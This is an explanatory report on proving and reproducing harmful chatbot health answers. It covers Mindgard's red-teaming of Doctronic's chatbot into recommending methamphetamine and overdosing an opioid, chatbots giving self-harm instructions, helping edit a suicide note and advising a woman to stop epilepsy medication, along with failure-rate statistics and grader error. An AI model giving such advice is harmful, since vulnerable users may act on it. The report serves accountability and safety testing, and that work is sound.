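In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and overstate the normal dose of a strong opioid painkiller, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The company's chief product officer said systems like this were among the easiest he had ever broken.

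Mindgard sells tools for finding such flaws, as MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) points out, so an alarming result is also good advertising. That is a reason to check how Mindgard presents its findings, but not much of a reason to doubt that the chatbot gave these answers, because Doctronic didn't deny it.

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how Doctronic responded to a report of flaws. Mindgard found the flaws on 9 January and asked Doctronic's support desk how to report them on 23 January. Someone there requested details, received a PDF and replied that they had passed it on internally. Two days later, an automated message closed the request. Mindgard wrote back on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. On 29 January, another automated message closed the request. Mindgard published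 its report on 3 March, 39 days after first contacting the company.

Axios mentions only the automated messages, which makes Doctronic look less responsive than it does in Mindgard's own timeline. But the timeline contains no reply about the flaws. Doctronic may still have worked on them, since closing a support ticket doesn't show what the engineers did.

The company's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, did respond once journalists were involved. He told Axios that Doctronic welcomes responsible disclosure and excludes controlled substances, including the painkiller in question, from all its programmes. He said that outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it.

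In a fuller reply to MedCity News, Pavelle said the Utah system is structured differently from the chatbot that Mindgard tested. He said it takes medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases, and works from a fixed list of 190 medicines. Pavelle accepted that a researcher could get a chatbot to produce unsafe text, but said this doesn't authorise a prescription or affect other users.

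If Pavelle's description is accurate, it strongly counters the fear that someone could prompt the Utah system to prescribe opioids. Mindgard never showed that this was possible, and says it requested no prescriptions and didn't interfere with any real consultation. The Axios headline, about tricking a bot that prescribes medicines, therefore implies more than Mindgard showed.

But Pavelle's answer does little to address the risk to people who use the public chatbot, where the failure happened. They can read dangerous advice and act on it without a prescription. Axios also notes that a malicious user could influence the chatbot's medical summaries. A physician might catch a mistake in a summary, but the test didn't measure how often that happens.

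Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company couldn't "prove or disprove the existence of another instance of the chatbot". The public had to rely on Doctronic and the state that had approved its pilot to know whether the claim about a separate system was true.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed with Doctronic that the findings didn't reflect the system used in the pilot. It also called independent testing valuable because it can expose cases that don't come up in ordinary use. The office said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had built in several safeguards, including review by physicians. According to MedCity News, these physicians work for Doctronic.

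In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Axios had described the pilot as renewing prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off, but the state explained that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Doctronic also had to report to the state every month.

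The state later published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%.

These results are encouraging for cases where patients want their usual medicine and answer honestly, but they don't measure how the system handles someone trying to deceive it. An outside test of the Utah system itself would measure that. In June the state's AI office said it was exploring a role for third-party auditors, according to *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026). Meanwhile the experiment had grown, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies.

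Doctronic's only recorded replies about the flaws themselves came after reporters called, so publicity may help, though this is only one case. Researchers can also get results by contacting companies directly. The chatbot companies changed their models after Schoene and Canca notified them. Common Sense Media also shared a draft of its findings with OpenAI.

### When a company cannot reproduce the answer

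A company that receives a report can often do more than try the prompt again. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan users' messages and uploads and the chatbot's answers. If the company still has the conversation, it can look up what the chatbot wrote. Unlike the mother, who has only what appears on her daughter's screen, the company can also find out which model answered, what instructions the app added and whether a classifier flagged the answer but let it through.

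Without those records, she can't tell what a company means when it says it couldn't reproduce an answer. An employee may have tried the prompt once and been refused, or may have used a newer model or an adult account with no memory of earlier chats. Or a team may have repeated the whole conversation hundreds of times on the original version without a failure. Only that last result would be strong evidence against a recurring failure, and even then the original answer could have been genuine.

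The company may also be right to doubt the report. The user may have left out earlier messages or forgotten about a custom instruction, and either could change the chatbot's answer.

A company can look up a reported conversation in its logs to confirm that the chatbot gave the answer, even if it never gives it again. It can also repeat the conversation to see whether the failure still happens, even if nobody can find the original. Microsoft requires both kinds of evidence from bounty hunters, who must include a conversation ID, which they get by typing a short command in the chat, and show that the flaw still occurs in the latest version. If Microsoft happens to fix the flaw before checking the report, the finder can lose the reward even though the flaw was real.

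Anthropic gives participants in its private bounty programme free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as its most advanced public model, which reduces doubt about whether they tested the right system. Researchers studying eating disorders would benefit from the same access, but Anthropic limits it to authorised testing in that programme, which focuses on biological threats.

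Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Logs contain people's medical worries, and a detailed account of how a filter works could help someone get around it. But a company could tell the person who reported a harmful answer which version it tested, how many times it tried to reproduce the problem and how many answers were harmful. This would let others check the company's denial without exposing another user.

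### What a good report would contain

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, but the four companies in the table still ask for different information. Anthropic has the most detailed list, though it is for security flaws. The company asks for the type and severity of the problem, its location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots or recordings, the possible impact, any suggested fix, and whether the finder plans to publish.

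Most of that list would suit a report of a harmful health answer, but because chatbots vary, the report needs several other details too. It should name the product and say whether the tester used the app or the API. It should give the date, the account's stated age, the memory setting and the full conversation, including any pretext. It should also say how many times the tester tried, how many answers were harmful and by what definition, and what happened when the tester asked the question plainly.

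Unlike a researcher, a frightened parent usually can't record all this in advance. If the parent reports the answer in the app, the company could fill in much of the information from its own records. A standard form would help most if it required the company to complete its part and send the parent a copy.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says leading companies' terms of service forbid outside safety research, so testers can lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for such work.

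HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, defines a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. In January 2026, it launched a standard version for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that this version covers people who study AI safety and unintended outputs, and that it builds on the US Justice Department's decision about four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

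HackerOne's AI safe harbour template protects testers only if the company they are testing has adopted it. A company that promises not to sue may still close the tester's account. The AI safe harbour entry is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, so the record doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted it.

Anthropic has a safe harbour for people who follow its disclosure rules in good faith, but those rules cover technical security flaws and exclude adversarial testing of its models. It's therefore doubtful whether a researcher who poses as a teenager with an eating disorder would qualify, even though Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email. The company also asks people who find security flaws not to tell anyone else until it gives written permission, though it says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing.

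These protections are mainly for people who test chatbots on purpose. For the mother who finds her daughter's conversation with a chatbot, the problem is more likely to be convincing others that it is genuine.

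## What proves that a chatbot gave the reported answer?

Suppose the mother takes the conversation about skipped lunches to a newspaper, and OpenAI replies that it can't comment on a picture of a phone. Three claims are now in dispute: that ChatGPT gave her daughter this answer, that it would give the answer again if somebody repeated the conversation, and, most broadly, that it gives such answers to people in ordinary use.

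A genuine record of the conversation is enough to prove that the chatbot gave the reported answer. Repeated trials can show whether the answer recurs, but only data from ordinary use can show how many people receive it.

Companies often reply to a different claim from the one in the report. The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) mentions an earlier case in which the same writer got a Google chatbot for teenagers to role-play a scene of sexual violence. Google called the interactions "far from typical" and said it had since added protections. That may be true, but it only addresses how often the chatbot does this and doesn't deny that the reported interactions happened.

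### From memory to company log

The table ranks the usual evidence that a chatbot gave an answer, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Very little | The exact words, the question and the earlier messages |
| Screenshot | A faulty memory of the wording | Everything off the screen, and usually the model version |
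| Full transcript | A misleading excerpt | Memory, custom instructions and often the model version |
| Shared link | Changes to the text after the chat | Memory, custom instructions and other chats |
| Data export | A misleading choice of chats | Deleted chats and the app's own instructions |
| Company log | Tampering by the user, and doubt about which model answered | Anything the company has deleted |

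Anyone can alter the text on a web page before taking a screenshot, or edit a transcript pasted into a document. A shared link is harder to fake because the copy of the conversation sits on the company's own website. But the link doesn't show custom instructions, which a user writes once and the app applies to every chat. Someone could use those instructions to tell the chatbot to give reckless advice, then ask an innocent question and share the result.

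A data export, the file of past conversations that a company sends a user on request, shows more of what came before the reported answer than a link to the conversation does. But the user can edit that file, so the link is better evidence that the words are genuine. Someone with both can check one against the other.

The company's log is the best record, but the company is a party to the dispute, can choose what to release, and may not have kept the log. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, OpenAI used to keep temporary chats and API outputs for 30 days. In May 2025 an American judge ordered the company to preserve them for a copyright case. VentureBeat reports that she indicated the order was temporary and asked for a plan to test whether deleted chats differ materially from those OpenAI retains. If people tend to delete their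 most painful conversations, the remaining logs will lack many of the chats relevant to disputes over harmful health content.

Even a perfect log can't show who was typing or whether they meant what they wrote.

### Tessa and the deleted denial

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was about to replace the people on its helpline with a chatbot called Tessa, according to Fortune (2023). Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and wrote on Instagram that everything it suggested had contributed to her own illness. She also said it gave her weight-loss advice after she told it about her eating disorder.

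Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications and marketing, commented under the post, "This is a flat out lie." The Daily Dot reports that Chase asked Maxwell for screenshots and later deleted her comments. The evidence for her denial is therefore now a screenshot. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures involving AI, says she apologised briefly before deleting the comments.

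Fortune attributes the accusation to NEDA "officials", but the comment in The Daily Dot's screenshot came from one executive. She made it before seeing Maxwell's evidence, so it wasn't a finding by the charity that the conversation never happened.

Maxwell's screenshots came from the person whose honesty was in question. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then tested Tessa herself and posted screenshots of similar advice. Her test makes it much harder to believe that Maxwell invented the problem, though it can't prove that Maxwell's images were genuine. The advice also needed little context to count as harmful, because people came to Tessa about eating disorders, whereas a general chatbot might reasonably discuss weight loss with an adult who asks.

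NEDA's chief executive, Elizabeth Thompson, told Insider that the charity had not seen messages of this kind before, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Both she and Maxwell could be right, because the failure might have been rare or new. NEDA withdrew Tessa and announced an investigation, saying that the "current version" may have given harmful information.

The version mattered because the way Tessa produced replies had reportedly changed. Researchers had designed it to give prewritten replies. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, told NPR in June 2023 that a systems upgrade the year before had added generative AI, which can compose new replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson told NPR that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it.

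If Thompson was right, NEDA's staff may have sincerely believed that Tessa couldn't give such advice, because the version they knew couldn't. But their belief wasn't evidence about the version Maxwell used. NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible, and neither account gives a reason to doubt Maxwell.

### Google's incomplete screenshots

People who report a bad answer from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, face the same problem of proof as people who report a bad chatbot answer. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) found misleading health information in several Overviews, including wrong dietary advice for people with pancreatic cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice", according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People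 at Risk of Harm* (2026).

Google objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". According to Search Engine Journal, the company said the summaries, from what it could assess, linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful.

The first objection is fair in principle, because a screenshot can cut off the search terms, the rest of the text and the links beside it. If a summary describes a popular myth and then corrects it, a screenshot that shows only the myth is misleading.

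But the surrounding text doesn't make every false statement harmless. One summary listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman with symptoms might read that, remember her last normal result and decide not to see a doctor. A link to a reputable website doesn't remove that risk, because she may never open it. To rebut this example, Google would have to show that the missing part of the summary corrected the mistake.

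The company's statement that the vast majority of summaries are accurate doesn't settle whether the screenshots are genuine either, because every screenshot could be real even if nearly all the other summaries are accurate.

Searching again couldn't prove what Google's summary had said. When the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, repeated exactly the same search, the summary changed and drew on different sources each time. A user who sees a bad summary may therefore have only one chance to record it. A screen recording that includes the search terms, the whole summary and the links would leave Google with much less to object to.

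Google had removed some of its health summaries by 12 January, according to *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026). The removals show that Google acted despite incomplete screenshots, but they don't prove that each reported example was accurate, because a company may remove a summary as a precaution.

### A poisoning without a transcript

In August 2025 three physicians published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about a 60-year-old man with paranoia and hallucinations. He had developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, after replacing table salt with a bromide compound for three months. He told his doctors he made the switch after consulting ChatGPT.

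The diagnosis is good evidence of what the patient swallowed but no evidence of what ChatGPT told him. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, the physicians couldn't verify the exchange. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the part of table salt he wanted to avoid, its answer also included bromide.

Their test makes the man's story more plausible, but it can't show what he asked, which matters as much as what ChatGPT answered. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes. The physicians wrote that he had read about the swap, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may have given a correct answer that he misapplied if he asked about chemistry in general, but the same answer was dangerous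 advice if he said he wanted something to put on his food. The word "likely" shows that the physicians were guessing which of these had happened.

Some press coverage was less careful. FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap, though it later mentions cleaning. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic journal article.

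In two statements reported by Live Science, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that ChatGPT gave the answer. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson referred a reporter to the company's terms, which say that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. According to *Diagnostic dilemma*, the company also said in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to encourage users to seek professional advice. OpenAI could have checked the conversation if it still existed and the man gave permission.

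A later test can't prove what the chatbot told the man. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that four chatbots answered his question in October 2026 without repeating the mistake. That is encouraging for people who ask now, but the man used an older model more than a year earlier.

A surviving conversation can show what the physicians could only guess. Antena 3's *ChatGPT a sfătuit o tânără cu epilepsie să renunțe la medicamente* relays a New York Times report about Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. She died after following a plan from ChatGPT to come off the medicine that controlled her seizures. Her parents found the conversations after her death and are suing OpenAI.

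The messages include both what she told ChatGPT and what it replied, so readers can judge the reply against what she had disclosed. She had stopped speaking for several minutes during a phone call with her father. The next day she described the episode to ChatGPT and asked whether it might not be serious, and it told her not to worry too much about her health.

Her record is also hard for outsiders to use. In 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, and a news report can quote only a tiny fraction of them. She wrote that question in Chinese, so most readers depend on a translator.

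### A reader's tip at The Atlantic

The Atlantic's 2025 report began with a tip from a man who had watched a show that mentioned Molech, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. He said that he casually asked ChatGPT for background and that it ended up generating a ritual offering. The magazine kept him anonymous, so outsiders can't question him or examine his account.

The magazine's writer and two colleagues tested his claim by starting separate chats with harmless questions about the same subject. They repeatedly got answers that encouraged self-harm and explained how to do it, on both free and paid versions of ChatGPT.

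This is stronger evidence than a screenshot from the man would have been, because three journalists saw the answers appear in their own chats. One unusual account or subscription level is also unlikely to have been the cause. However, the journalists knew what they were looking for, and the writer steered the conversation by proposing an offering that involved self-injury. Their tests show that ChatGPT could give such answers in July 2025, but not how much the man had steered his own conversation. The article also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't work out a failure rate.

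When the writer asked ChatGPT directly for self-harm instructions, it responded with a crisis hotline. An employee who typed only that question would have missed the failure, so the company needs the whole conversation to check such a report.

The writer sent OpenAI portions of the chats and asked for an interview. The company declined, which doesn't prove anything but left the journalists' account unchallenged. The Atlantic disclosed a corporate partnership with OpenAI, so the magazine had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

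*Incident 1149* in the AI Incident Database also records the case and describes the answers as "reportedly" appearing on both versions. The entry's only source is The Atlantic's article, so it isn't independent confirmation. Dozens of news sites repeating one screenshot don't independently confirm it either.

### Access to the chats of people who have died

Laura Reiley, an American journalist, has argued that researchers need to see the conversations themselves. Her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Infobae's *OpenAI interrumpe entrevista a Sam Altman* (2026) recounts that Rottenberg had talked about her distress for months with a customised version of ChatGPT that she called Harry. The chatbot did not tell her to harm herself, but it helped her edit her suicide note.

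Rottenberg left hundreds of pages of conversations, according to Complex, and had hidden much of her distress from her family, friends and therapist, so the chats may be the fullest record of her last months. A single excerpt could make the chatbot's behavior look better or worse than it was, because the chatbot helped with the note but also gave kinder replies and did not urge her to die.

In a Vanity Fair interview published on 5 October 2026, the magazine's editor asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about using such conversations to improve how the company handles mental health crises. Altman said even experts weren't sure what to do. He objected to giving researchers people's private data from some of their hardest moments.

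Infobae quotes Sam Altman as saying "probably not without their consent" and concludes that he did not fully rule out releasing chats. TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026) gives a longer quotation, in which he immediately corrects himself to "not without their consent". That wording still allows for releasing chats with consent.

Reiley replied in an essay four days later. She called Altman's appeal to privacy "a little rich" from an industry that profits from personal information, according to TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026). She also rejected his remark about experts, because researchers have said clearly that they need user data and chatbot conversations. She would gladly share her daughter's chats if they could help explain how someone moves from vague suicidal thoughts to acting on a plan.

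The charge of hypocrisy is the weaker part of her argument, since a company's commercial use of private data doesn't justify sharing more of it. But OpenAI doesn't keep chats completely private. Its staff can read them to improve the model and watch for misuse, according to Dazed. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that a court in a copyright case has also ordered the company to turn over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

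Removing those details would be much harder in a case like Rottenberg's. Hundreds of pages about one person's life can identify her without her name, and they may contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Altman has pointed out that conversations with a doctor, lawyer or therapist have legal protection that conversations with ChatGPT lack. If users expected strangers to read their chats after they died, some might hide their distress from the chatbot too.

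Altman's objection is much weaker against Reiley's offer than against a general release, because she already has her daughter's chats and wants researchers to read them. It is still unclear whose consent counts. Rottenberg can no longer give hers, and because she hid her despair from her mother, she might not have wanted her mother to decide. OpenAI could avoid this problem in future by asking adult users whether researchers may study their chats after they die.

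Reiley can give researchers her copy of the chats without OpenAI's help, but only OpenAI can confirm that a copy matches its log and add the technical details that the user never saw. If a family asks, the company could do both without opening anyone else's chats.

Reiley also uploaded the manuscript of her book about Sophie to ChatGPT and asked it to evaluate its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted. That reply is not evidence of what it said in the original conversations, because it was responding to the manuscript. Asking a chatbot whether it gave a harmful answer is no substitute for a record of the conversation.

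## How many tests show that a failure is reproducible?

A genuine record proves only that the chatbot gave the answer once. Suppose OpenAI finds the daughter's conversation about skipped lunches in its logs and accepts that ChatGPT wrote the harmful answer. An employee then repeats the conversation ten times, gets ten good answers, and tells the mother that the company couldn't reproduce the problem. The employee may be honest, and the failure may still be there. If ChatGPT gives the harmful answer in 2% of such conversations, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in ten tries.

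The number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare a failure the tester wants to detect. Ten tests will almost certainly detect a failure that happens half the time. Detecting one that happens 2% of the time takes about 150 tests, and more if the tests resemble one another or the grader makes mistakes.

### Why an honest repeat can fail

A chatbot's reply to the same message can vary by chance alone. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the chatbot picks each fragment of its reply, and users of consumer apps normally can't change it. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely fragment, so the same message should always get the same reply, but often it doesn't. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of several hundred harmful requests five times to small open-weight models at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4%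 of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The remaining variation comes from the computers that run the model. A server groups users' messages into batches, which grow and shrink with traffic. The size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because computers round off long decimals, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two fragments are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues in a paper quoted by Willison (2025) that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services can give different replies to the same prompt. The daughter at midnight and the employee at noon could therefore get different replies even if nothing else differed.

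More runs will deal with both of these causes, but they won't help if the employee is testing a different system from the one the daughter used, most obviously because of an update. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* that chatbot web apps update silently and often, so their own results may already be out of date.

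Successive versions of a model can differ a lot in how often they give harmful answers. When Stamatis and colleagues sent the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts on suicide and self-harm to three OpenAI models through the API, the share of harmful answers was 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. They also asked the models 30 questions about suicide, six of which clinicians had rated as very high risk. GPT-5.1 answered one of those six directly 81% of the time, while GPT-5.2's average rate of direct answers across all six was 0.17%. Anyone who read a report about GPT-5.1 and tried that question on GPT-5.2 would almost certainly not have got a direct answer, even though the report was correct.

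Two accounts can also get different systems on the same day. Companies often release a change to a small share of users first, and they may offer different features or follow different rules in different countries. Routing and memory can make the employee's test differ from the daughter's chat.

Sometimes a company can't reproduce a failure because it has already fixed it. But ten good answers from the new version aren't enough to tell whether the failure was fixed or just didn't occur by chance. The company would also have to test the old version, which outsiders usually can't do.

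### How often refusals flip

Larsen measured how often models respond differently to the same request. Each of 876 harmful requests was run 20 times on each of four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across all 20 runs, the grade changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. The range was 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature zero alone and 12.6% to 23.6% at the highest temperature alone.

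Those rates probably overstate the problem for health content. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Some flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen merged the three grades into two, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on whether a partial answer counted as compliance.

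However, the self-harm group contained only 15 requests, which Larsen picked out by keyword, and all of them came from standard collections of bluntly worded harmful requests. The models' responses were least consistent on borderline requests. Many health questions are borderline and unlike the requests in these collections. For example, a girl might ask how to avoid a conversation with her mother about lunch.

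Cantor and colleagues provide better evidence for health questions in consumer apps. In March 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, in the public web apps. (They also tested the API.) They used a separate browser session for each trial and turned off memory where they could. They checked a sample of the results by hand, in case the apps treated automated typing differently, and found nearly the same pattern.

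Clinicians had rated 11 of the questions as high or very high risk, which gives 55 pairs of question and app. In 25 of these pairs, the app answered directly in some runs and avoided the question in others. In 11 of those 25, the app answered directly in six or fewer of 100 runs.

In one of the 11 questions, a user who feels out of options asks whether suicide may be justified. Claude, Grok and Llama each answered it directly in 3 of 100 runs, ChatGPT in 34 and Gemini in 52. Someone who asked Claude this question ten times would have about a 74% chance of never seeing a direct answer.

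The team counted an answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. A kind reply that argued against suicide could count, so these figures are not failure rates. The results do show that a consumer app can respond to the same risky question in two different ways, even when testers keep the conditions as similar as they can.

### What ten clean tries can prove

If a failure has probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

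$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a chatbot fails in 2% of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in ten runs is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. A tester needs at least 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 149 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n \le 0.05$.

A tester usually doesn't know the failure rate and wants to know what a clean result rules out. The same formula works in reverse. Setting the chance of $n$ clean runs to 5% and solving for the rate gives

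$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were higher than $p_{\max}$, a set of tests with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The 5% cut-off is a convention, and a company that wanted more certainty could choose 1%.

| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this result if the failure rate is 2% | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 3 | 94% | 63% |
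| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 20 | 67% | 14% |
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 149 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

The last column gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After ten tries without a failure, the true rate could well be zero, but it could also be one in four, and the employee who wrote to the mother can't tell which.

Advice on sample sizes is often meant for purposes other than reproducing a failure. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B the majority verdict from three runs matched the majority verdict from all 20 for 95% of the prompts. That is reasonable for comparing models. But if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one run out of 20, the majority verdict is "safe", and three runs will usually produce only safe answers.

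Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 safety and security prompts, running each prompt three times and then 100 times. For every model, some prompts that produced no failures in three runs did produce failures in the longer test. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That is enough to measure a common failure, but the table shows that 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6%.

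Small samples also limit what people who report failures can claim. If a journalist gets one harmful answer in ten tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The journalist can accurately report that one of ten tries produced a harmful answer, but ten tries are far too few to show that ChatGPT does this 10% of the time.

A tester who keeps trying will eventually find a failure in any chatbot whose failure rate isn't zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, therefore recommends that testers choose the number of attempts in advance, report both the failure rate per attempt and the chance of at least one failure, and explain what they do when an attempt succeeds early.

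The share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer can be much higher than the share of all answers that are harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each and checked the answers by hand. About 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If every request had the same failure rate, a rate of about half a percent would be enough to produce that result. The same test could therefore lead to an alarming headline or a reassuring company statement, depending on which figure is reported.

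### Two hundred runs that are worth 42

The formulas assume that each run is independent, but runs on one account often aren't. They share the account's memory, the user's estimated age and country, and perhaps the account's place in a staged rollout. A protective setting on the account may prevent the failure in every run.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, $\rho$. At 0, two runs on the same account are no more alike than two runs on different accounts. At 1, every run on an account gives the same result, so the second adds nothing to the first. With $N$ runs in total and $m$ runs on each account, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

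$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Suppose a team uses 10 accounts with 20 runs each, and the correlation is 0.2. The denominator is $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 42 independent ones. If none of them shows the failure, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 7%. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 1.5%.

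Repeating the conversation more times on the same ten accounts barely helps. With this correlation, those runs can never be worth more than 50 independent ones. Spreading the same 200 runs over 50 accounts, four on each, makes them worth 125 independent runs.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. A team with enough failures can estimate the correlation from its own results by checking whether the failures cluster on a few accounts. If a test produces no failures, the team cannot estimate the correlation, so it has to assume a value and say so. Results from separate accounts can also be correlated, for example when the accounts share a busy server. Broadwater acknowledges this and warns that estimates that assume independence may look more certain than they are.

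Answers also cluster by question. Cantor and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each app using only 30 questions, and their statistical model allowed for some questions being more likely than others to get a direct answer. Asking one question a hundred times gives a good measure of the response to that question, but little evidence about the response to a question on another subject.

### When the grader is wrong

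Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that a grader marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it marks as safe. Even a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure.

If 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, its true failure rate is 2%. A grader might catch 18 of the harmful answers but also wrongly flag 49 (5%) of the 980 safe ones. A team relying on that grader would count 67 harmful answers and report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

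If the company looks through the 67 flagged answers, it will find that 49 are safe and 18 are harmful. It can fairly say that the test exaggerated the problem, but it would be wrong to conclude that there was no problem.

A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.067 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

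When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's estimated specificity. If the specificity were 93.3% instead of 95%, the grader would flag the same 6.7% of answers from a chatbot that never gave a harmful one. It is safer for people to check every flagged answer, along with a sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

Automated graders can be much less accurate than in this example. The keyword grader in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, all 50 requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with about 42% when graded by hand. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their automated judge reported a successful jailbreak in 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless prompts.

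Graders can also give different grades to identical text. Larsen looked at cases in which a model had given five identical replies to the same request. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the grades differed in 9 of 154 such cases. Some apparent changes in a chatbot's behaviour therefore come from inconsistent grading.

Most studies report how often their grader agrees with people, but a high percentage can be misleading. If 2% of answers are harmful, a grader that marks every answer as safe will be right 98% of the time and miss every harmful one. Agreement also tends to be lower on the answers that matter most. The classifier used by Cantor and colleagues matched human judgement on 96.3% of 300 answers, but on 90% of those to high-risk questions.

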